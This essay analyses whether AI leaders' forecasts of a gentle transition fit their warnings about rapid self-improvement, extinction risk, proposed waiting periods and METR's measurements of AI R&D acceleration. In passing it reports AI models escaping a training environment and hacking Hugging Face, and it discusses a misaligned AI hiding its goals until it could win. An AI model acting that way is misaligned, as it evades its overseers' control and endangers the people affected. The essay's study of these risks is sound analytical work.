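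Amodei promises that even if the transition is deliberately slowed, "progress will still seem fast". This is one of the few remarks in these texts about how the change will feel, and it differs sharply from Altman's expectation in 2025 that an accelerating transition would feel gentle.

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella all backed the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and then "Washington called it a hoax".

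### A speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" developers need to slow down enough to steer. He proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and capability thresholds that a developer may pass only with matching gains in safety.

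The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei says recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a broad spectrum, though people discuss it as if it were either happening or not. At one end is using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, and at the other is full RSI. He says AI isn't capable of full RSI yet but may be in the near future, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let it happen. To draw a line between the two ends, he suggests that when a significantly more capable model appears, nobody be allowed to use it to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

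Some arithmetic shows what a wait does. (The numbers are illustrative and not Amodei's.) Suppose that one generation of AI takes six months to build the next, and that each generation after that takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … months

which never exceeds a year, however many generations there are. Real research would run short of chips and electricity long before that, but this is the runaway process that people fear. Now add a fixed wait of *d* days to every generation. *n* generations take at least *n* × *d* days, and the total no longer has a ceiling. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four.

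The wait therefore has little effect at first and more as the process speeds up. Fourteen days add about 8% to a six-month cycle but would make a three-day cycle almost six times as long. This fits Amodei's claim, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), that a wait would keep self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". But the wait limits only the number of steps, not their size. Research can also continue with the previous model during the wait, and someone must decide which models count as new.

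Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier. During that time, its staff may use a new model for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer.

The company has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. Parekh adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

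### Is it enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, can hardly find words for how inadequate he finds the 14 days. He had already attacked the September essay by describing a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where its edge is. He wrote that the only sensible thing is to stop the car, and he took Amodei to be proposing to slow down to about 50. After reading Part 2, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that he had been too generous and should have written 85 instead of 50.

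To support this, he calculates the total delay if, once self-improvement takes off, it takes six generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months. He considers this estimate optimistic, partly because six generations may be too many and partly because it assumes that nobody makes progress during the waits.

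The same sum gives a rather different answer for the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law. Six of these waits come to 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half, which falls within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Häggström knows about this longer proposal but objects that Amodei won't adopt it until OpenAI and the other competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

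A more detailed estimate is less kind to the longer wait. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI might develop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median delay from each of Amodei's measures:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
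| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining, which doesn't stop other research, postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, even the legal version of the wait would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei wants.

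*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial". He is judging the delay against the race between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large part of a lead that small, so Anthropic may be giving up a lot competitively for a very small delay. This is a good argument for binding every company at once, but it also makes Anthropic's sacrifice a less reliable measure of how much safer anyone is.

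Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a first step, and this is also its usual defense. Lifland partly agrees. He calls the wait "non-negligible", thinks it useful to practice the technique, and describes the essay as a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Companies need to find out whether they can keep a new model away from their own researchers before a law depends on it, and two weeks is a reasonable length for a trial. But the trial is worth much more if longer waits follow, and those depend on competitors and on Congress.

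Häggström's arithmetic is fair enough, but the disagreement is about how close the canyon is. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely more than he argues for it, and that he has to, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing while setting a good example. Lifland doubts that it can because he thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei includes China in his plan, but Part 2 is mostly about American law and doesn't give the most important number here, which is how long it will take to learn how to control a superintelligence.

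### OpenAI's limit on how far

Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day that Amodei published Part 2. Amodei would limit how often AI can improve AI, while Altman and Brockman would limit how far AI gets ahead of people. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future for it, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

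*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles that OpenAI proposes. First, companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Second, a company should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold. Like Amodei, OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

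OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

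A single number that every company can compute is useful for comparing models. It's less obviously useful for a limit defined relative to people, because a better score at predicting text doesn't show how much better a model is than people at running a company or breaking into a computer. OpenAI seems to recognize this problem, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

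But it doesn't say where that threshold should be. Constantin notes that it also doesn't say who would check that companies obey or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on learning and technology, called OpenAI's statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

That is a little harsh. A company can't set a shared limit by itself, and the commitment to do without superintelligence altogether is strong if OpenAI means it. But OpenAI could have named a limit for its own models, as Anthropic did with its 14 days. The same OpenAI statement says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and until OpenAI gives a number, nobody can tell at what point it thinks that building should stop.

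Altman didn't give one on the December podcast either. He said he wasn't confident that full self-improvement would go well for people, so there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". This covers both Amodei's kind of limit and OpenAI's. According to Stanciuc, Altman wanted all the laboratories to share these limits. He thought this mattered more than a rule that would let everybody use a new model before its developer used it for automated research.

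Altman's reason for a cap was that things people can't understand may also be harder for them to control. But he didn't think the limit had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". If the cap rises only as fast as people get smarter, it will be very tight. Altman must either expect people to improve remarkably quickly, perhaps with AI's help, or expect the cap to rise mostly for other reasons, such as better safety methods.

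### The warnings beside the gradual claim

Most of these warnings are about capability, so they don't contradict the claim that the transition will feel gradual. A country of geniuses could exist for some time before most people's days changed much. Amodei expects such a delay. He thinks AI may be more capable than everyone within one or two years, but that it may take up to five to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs. Clark's 60% and the discussion of waiting periods are also about what happens inside laboratories, so Altman could accept them and still expect ordinary family life to continue.

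There are a few important exceptions. Near the end of the January essay, Amodei writes that "the years in front of us will be impossibly hard", and that people will have to give more than they think they can. This forecast of what people will experience is very hard to reconcile with Altman's "impressive but manageable". The disagreement doesn't show that either man contradicts himself, though. Amodei has promised that the outcome can be good, but in these essays he never promises a gentle transition. It is mainly Altman whose own views are in tension.

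Altman can ease that tension by making the gentle outcome depend on what people do, and the texts of late 2026 do this much more openly than his 2025 essay. He did say in the essay that the safety problems needed solving, but most of his reasons for expecting a gentle transition were facts about people and exponentials that would hold whatever the companies did. He now wants caps on speed and capability, and an agreement among competitors. Amodei's Part 2 is also conditional, since the risks become very small only "with the right choices".

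If Clark is right about 2028, full RSI will soon be possible, and the main obstacle to it will be restraint. Neither Altman nor Amodei gives a probability that the companies will hold back. Parekh's account of September, when several chief executives were in favor and Washington was scornful, doesn't inspire much confidence that they will, although the White House has since advocated, in its Accord on Super Intelligence, steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days, although its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. That choice is probably the best evidence so far of what a worried company will do without being forced.

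## Signing the 2023 extinction statement while expecting a gentle outcome

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the best-known warning about AI, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Altman wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would probably feel manageable. Whether one person can believe both depends on how little the statement commits its signatories to, and on what else they have said about the odds of extinction.

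### The sentence they signed

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the sentence on May 30, 2023, and verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Altman signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also signed. Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's work on AI, signed as head of the start-up Inflection AI. Meta's leaders did not sign.

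The sentence gives no date or probability, and it doesn't specify how AI might kill everyone or how quickly. The center kept it short on purpose. It thought people found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Fewer people would probably have signed a more detailed statement.

Signing the statement is compatible with almost any forecast. Plenty of people want governments to work hard at preventing nuclear war without expecting one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be nearly certain that things will go well and still have reason enough to sign, because with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance comes to 80 million deaths on average. The press release's headline, which put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", sounds more alarming, but the center wrote it, and the signatories agreed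 only to the statement.

### What Altman and Amodei say about the odds

Altman had published a far more detailed warning in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. In the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a machine might wipe people out without hating them, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. It would be pursuing some other goal, and most goals could make use of resources that people need. He asked how humanity could survive the development of such a machine and answered, "It may not be possible."

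Altman thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone, so "greatest" here doesn't mean most likely. He came closer to giving a probability at an Airbnb conference that June. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him as saying that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this puts the chance above 50%, and someone who believes that can't call a gentle transition probable. The part about great companies suggests he was at least half joking. But he also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety, which suggests the worry was real.

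Altman's recent statements sound calmer and are vaguer. On July 30, 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He answered "very low" and declined to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September he called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable" and said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). In an October interview with Vanity Fair, he said the chance of AI ending civilization was "non-zero", according to 赵's Chinese-language report *Altman深度访谈*.

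These answers don't contradict one another, but the first two fit together badly. "Very low" is an estimate too, with the figure left off. If nobody can tell whether the chance is 10%, it's unclear how Altman can tell that it is far below that. ("Non-zero" is safe because it's true of almost anything.)

Altman also posted in September that AI could go "very badly" if people lost control of it, or if one person, company or country used it to gain enormous power. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him calling the way between these outcomes a "narrow middle path", which suggests he thinks it would be easy to miss. He may think that extinction is very unlikely but that other bad outcomes are not. If so, "very low" was an honest answer to the reporter's question, but it left out much of what worries him.

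At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably terrible. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25%, slightly above Elon Musk's 10% to 20%. Some of that spread may come from the wording of the question, since "really, really badly" covers more than extinction.

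Six weeks after the statement came out, Amodei was already warning that AI could become too independent for people to control (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). In January 2026 he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been in 2023. He may have meant closer in time rather than more likely to end badly, so the remark doesn't show whether his 25% estimate has changed.

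Some of his staff are at least as worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Whether the reassurance has a condition

The most generous way to reconcile the signature with the gentle forecast is to read the forecast as a description of a world in which people have dealt with the dangers. Amodei reads his own work this way, describing his hopeful 2024 essay as the dream of a civilization "where the risks had been addressed". Read this way, the forecast is compatible with a 25% chance of disaster, because it only describes what life might be like if the disaster doesn't happen.

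The evidence is mixed on whether Altman expects a gentle outcome only under certain conditions. Some of the evidence in *The Gentle Singularity* suggests that he does. His plan puts solving the alignment problem before any wide release of superintelligence, and the essay ends with a wish rather than a prediction.

By September 2026 he was describing the first step as a rule for his company. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) summarizes his view that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible case that people can monitor and control the model and that it does what they intend. Shontell reports that Altman would have no problem going against his investors if he needed to stop development altogether. If he means this, his reassurance amounts to saying that either the transition goes well or OpenAI doesn't build the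 technology. That is a better position than hoping alignment works out, although it covers only one company.

The trouble is the forecast itself. Altman wrote that "probably living through it will feel impressive but manageable", and there is no "if" in the sentence. Safety comes up in the next paragraph, among the "serious challenges to confront along with the huge upsides". Elsewhere in the essay he attaches conditions when he wants them. With abundant intelligence and energy people can in theory have anything else, he writes, but he adds "good governance" in parentheses. He says society will learn from its mistakes "if we can harness the collective will and wisdom of people". The forecast gets a "probably" instead. (One could find a condition in "living through it", since only survivors live through anything, but that would be a poor sort of reassurance.)

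It matters whether he meant "probably" or "if", because the conditional claim can be true when the unconditional one is false. Suppose someone thinks developers have a 50% chance of solving alignment in time, and that the transition has a 90% chance of being manageable if they do and no chance if they don't. That person can say with great confidence that the transition will be manageable if developers solve alignment, but can't say that it will probably be manageable, because the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.

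On balance, the conditional reading fits Amodei well and the essay as a whole fairly well, but it doesn't fit Altman's most reassuring sentence. That sentence reads more naturally as an unconditional prediction that the transition will probably be gentle, which leaves some chance of catastrophe. This position is consistent, but the probabilities he assigns to a gentle transition and to extinction can't total more than 100%.

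### How much room a risk of catastrophe leaves

Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance has 90% left to divide between a gentle transition and a rough one that humanity survives, such as one with mass unemployment or a few terrible attacks. If they give the gentle transition 60% and the rough one 30%, the gentle transition is easily the most likely of the three outcomes, and they can honestly predict it. But they can't assert it with 95% confidence, because they can be at most 90% confident, and only if they think a rough transition is impossible.

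Written out, with *c* for the chance of catastrophe, *r* for a rough but survivable transition and *g* for a gentle one:

*g* = 1 − *c* − *r*

The ceiling is 1 − *c*. The rough middle usually matters more, because most people who worry about AI expect at least some trouble short of extinction. If "probably" means at least 70%, as in the earlier example, the room left for trouble shrinks quickly as *c* grows:

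| Chance of catastrophe | Highest possible confidence in a gentle transition | Most that can go to a rough transition if a gentle one is to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (one guess at Altman's "very low") | 99% | 29% |
| 10% (the least that Hubinger's view allows) | 90% | 20% |
| 25% (Amodei) | 75% | 5% |

Someone who shares Amodei's 25% estimate could therefore still think a gentle transition is the most likely outcome. But to call it probable in this sense, they would need to hold the strange belief that anything between a gentle transition and a disaster is very unlikely.

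Amodei gives a 75% chance that things go "really, really well" and a 25% chance that they go badly, which leaves nothing in between. He was speaking to an audience and probably rounding. "Really, really well" must describe where the world ends up, possibly after a very rough transition, since he expects the coming years to be "impossibly hard". He presumably puts the chance of a gentle transition well below 75%.

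Altman's positions are easier to reconcile, though he may not have specific probabilities in mind. If he puts the chance of extinction at 1%, he can sign the statement, expect considerable trouble and still say "probably manageable". That is harder if his other main fear, a small group using AI to seize power, is much more likely than extinction, because both count toward the total chance of a bad outcome. The two positions are consistent as long as that total is 30% or less, but he has never said whether it is.

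### Calm years before a loss of control

A gentle transition and a catastrophe are alternatives over the whole course of events, as the table shows, but a catastrophe can also follow a gentle period. Several years can feel normal and then end in a loss of control, and someone who predicted normal years would have been right about all but the last.

In 2015, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that progress may look "relatively slow and then all of a sudden go vertical", so that things get out of control very quickly. He added in parentheses that it might instead be more gradual, and "we may barely perceive it happening". He was describing gradual progress as another way people might lose control, and one they would be less likely to notice. Ten years later, he offered a gradual singularity as a reason to expect that people will cope.

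He still seems to have the older worry. According to 凤凰网, he said on the December 2026 podcast that the AI industry had implicitly offered the public material abundance in exchange for freedom and the power to shape the future, which sounded like an invitation to become a happy pet. He called this both a failure of communication and the wrong direction for the technology. Life as a happy pet might feel gentle every day, but it would still be the first of his two ways for AI to go very badly, so he can't judge an outcome only by how gentle it feels.

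How much should a calm stretch reassure anyone, then? It depends on how often a disaster would give warning in ordinary life. Suppose two calm years are 95% likely if things are going to end well and 80% likely if they are going to end in a sudden loss of control. Someone who began with a 10% chance of catastrophe should then, by Bayes' rule, lower it to

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

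and someone who began at Amodei's 25% should go down to about 22%. The calm is evidence, but there is very little of it. If disasters nearly always announced themselves, so that only 20% of them followed two calm years, the same calm would bring 10% down to about 2%. Mowshowitz's claim that the absence of a rupture doesn't bear on the question at all is therefore a slight exaggeration if the first set of numbers is about right, and badly wrong if the second is.

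There are reasons to think the first set is closer. An AI with goals its makers don't share gains little by acting on them while it can still be switched off, so serious trouble may not come until the AI is capable enough to succeed. Nuclear war, which the signatories chose as a comparison, is similar in that decades have passed without one, yet it could begin and largely end within a day. People estimating that risk study false alarms and near misses, and learn little from the number of days without a war.

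AI has had near misses as well. According to Fortune, Altman described the models' escape in July as OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. The models escaped before they were capable of winning, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that some faults will show up early. But the warning appeared in a company's test environment and didn't change most people's week, so a survey of how manageable life felt that month would have missed it. Even the people closest to the danger adjust to it. Altman told Fortune "You get used to anything" when asked about the burden of running OpenAI amid fears about safety.

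Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board in September 2026. In November he told an audience that there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop them from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins (2026) quotes the remark with some scorn in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*. Christiano's listeners had presumably had a fairly normal year, but he didn't think this counted for much. His figure made another normal year up to 80% likely, so a prediction of one would probably come true, but it would tell the audience almost nothing about the risk he was describing.

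### Leaving the condition out

Even if Altman had the condition in mind when he wrote his forecast, many readers missed it. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and takes its central thesis to be that AI "is all upside". A much friendlier reader, fasterplease, summarized it as "Keep calm and carry on" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. Mowshowitz quoted the safety passage in full but still thought that much of the essay amounted to telling people not to worry and not to regulate Altman.

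The Ars Technica reading is unfair, given how much trouble the essay predicts. But when a hostile reader and a friendly one take much the same cheerful message from an essay, its author is partly responsible for that message. People make plans based on such messages. A legislator who believes the transition will be manageable has less reason to spend a year on AI safety law, even though a manageable transition may depend on that law.

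The obvious reply is that nobody attaches every condition to every sentence. A pilot who announces a landing at six o'clock doesn't add "unless we crash". The same defense applies to the 2023 statement, which doesn't say how likely its signatories thought people were to survive. Someone who read only that statement might never guess that Altman thought extinction was very unlikely.

This reply has some merit, but the pilot can leave the condition out for two reasons that don't clearly apply to AI: a crash is extremely unlikely, and every passenger already knows that planes can crash. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A pilot who believed the current flight carried a similar risk, and mentioned only the landing time, would be hiding the most important thing the passengers could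 know. The omission is therefore ordinary speech if the speaker puts the risk at one in a thousand, but inexcusable at Amodei's 25%. Because Altman refuses to give even a range, his readers can't tell which case applies to him.

Altman also couldn't count on readers to supply the condition themselves. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, so the general fear was common. But many people apparently didn't know that the people building AI shared it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", his post drew over 110 million views. Axios describes a panic among millions who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. The 2023 statement was meant to make the experts' concern common knowledge,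 but three years later it hadn't done so.

Altman could easily have fixed the sentence in his 2025 forecast by adding a condition, such as the "if all goes well" that he put before his Renaissance comparison in December 2026. That condition gives a listener reason to ask how likely a good outcome is.

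## Whether fast AI progress and slowly changing lives can go together

The most common way to reconcile claims of a gradual transition with warnings of rapid takeoff is to argue that AI can improve very quickly inside laboratories while most people's lives change about as slowly as usual. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI turns out to be safe. Altman made a version of it in his 2026 remarks about inertia, and Amodei had published a more careful version nearly two years earlier.

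### What intelligence has to wait for

Economists ask how much extra output comes from adding more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks the same question about intelligence, and lists five things that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for or work around:

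- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to come one after another because each builds on the last.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Being cleverer might not help them much, except in building a bigger accelerator sooner.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
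- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that shares human values wouldn't simply override them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei uses the list to reject the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he writes. But he finds it equally implausible that more intelligence would add very little. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that people could have made many of these discoveries much sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Waiting for cell cultures to grow did not cause that delay. He therefore thinks that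 a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei also expects that these limits will hold AI back a great deal at first, but that it will find ways around most of them over time, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish or by improving how clinical trials work. His argument therefore supports a slow start much more than it supports a transition that stays slow.

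In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which society transforms will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor introduced a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

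Kapoor and colleagues class many AI chief executives as technological determinists, who believe that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is unfair, because the essay discusses bottlenecks at length. Both sides discuss clinical trials as a bottleneck and think that people can make them faster. Amodei expects AI to do much of the work of getting around this bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers and regulators to rethink how drug testing works, which could take much longer, since a legislature might debate a reform for years even if an AI drafted it in an afternoon.

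### Growth that looks the same every year

If a measure of AI capability doubles every *T* months, then over any twelve months it grows by a factor of

2^(12/*T*)

This formula gives the same yearly growth factor whatever the date. With a doubling time of 6 months, capability grows fourfold in both the first year and the tenth. This is the sound part of Altman's argument that an exponential feels gradual to the people living through it.

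But exponential progress changes life at a steady pace only if each doubling of capability changes an ordinary day about as much as the last one did. If people respond to the absolute amount of capability instead, each year is four times as disruptive as the year before. The limits Amodei describes are a reason to expect something closer to the steady pace, at least in fields like medicine.

All of this assumes that the doubling time stays the same, and AI that speeds up AI research may shorten it. Suppose that the first doubling takes 6 months and that each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The first five doublings then take

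6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + 3.07 + 2.46 ≈ 20 months

and the sixth takes about 2. In general, *n* doublings take 30 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) months, which gets closer and closer to 30 but never reaches it. This is the kind of runaway that Amodei's proposed waiting period would interrupt.

In this example, capability no longer grows by the same factor each year. It grows about fivefold in the first twelve months, about thirtyfold in the next twelve, and more than 250-fold in the five months after that. Limits on chips and electricity would stop the doublings before month 30, but the first seven, which multiply capability by 128, fit into two years.

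### When the doublings get shorter

Whether self-improvement shortens the doubling time depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a toy example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. A single AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and what it learns makes its software twice as efficient, so the same chips can now run two copies. The next doubling takes four papers because ideas are harder to find, but two researchers finish them in two months, so progress still speeds up.

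If the second doubling takes eight papers, the two researchers need four months, and progress slows. Davidson calls accelerating progress "foom" and slowing progress "fizzle". Which one happens depends on whether each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

Davidson's other work puts the same condition into a single number, *r*, which is how many times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Since twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, the time per doubling changes by a factor of

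2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

which is below 1, meaning that doublings get shorter, only when *r* is above 1. In the toy example, *r* is about 2.4 in the fast case and 0.7 in the slow one. The series that converges at 30 months needs an *r* of about 1.5, so that each doubling takes 60% more work and twice as many researchers share it.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for the most advanced AI. Davidson cited research on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, in which the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. That puts *r* just above 1, but the data were noisy and came from a much simpler kind of AI.

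Progress could also stall when *r* is above 1, because AI research needs more than researchers. One of the two bottlenecks Davidson discusses at length is that companies have to retrain their models to use some new ideas, which takes months. He thinks fast progress would partly solve this. A company whose software had become 10,000 times as efficient could train for one month instead of three and lose only a factor of three of that gain.

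The other objection is that testing ideas takes computing power, and large experiments can run for weeks. Davidson considers this the strongest objection, though not a decisive one. Tireless AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as they have an answer, or learn to predict large experiments from small ones. He reports that economists tend to be more skeptical. On an extreme version of their view, progress could never be more than two or three times as fast as before, however many AI researchers a company had. People might also insist on approving important decisions, which would slow progress, and Davidson hopes they will.

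### What METR and OpenAI measured

Three years after that talk, Anthropic let METR look for a speed-up inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks there between August and October and interviewed about fifteen employees. The work took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team studied test scores for released and unreleased models, staffing, employee surveys and the computing power used for training.

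METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

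METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. But readers can't check most of its reasons. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

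Even the speed-up is hard to see from outside the AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise hasn't changed. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

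When the rate of progress doubles, the doubling time halves. In the series that converges at 30 months, that halving takes about 15 months, so METR's estimate roughly fits the early part of such a series. It also fits a one-time improvement, because comparing the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since then can't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

Epoch AI, a research group, had the same difficulty in April 2026 in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* It fitted eight growth curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That would mean progress sped up once and was otherwise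 steady. But several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't tell which kind of growth it was.

If overall progress is twice as fast, the researchers' own work must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.) Models improve through better software and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to explain the doubling. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they must be working four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough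 estimate for today to ten times.

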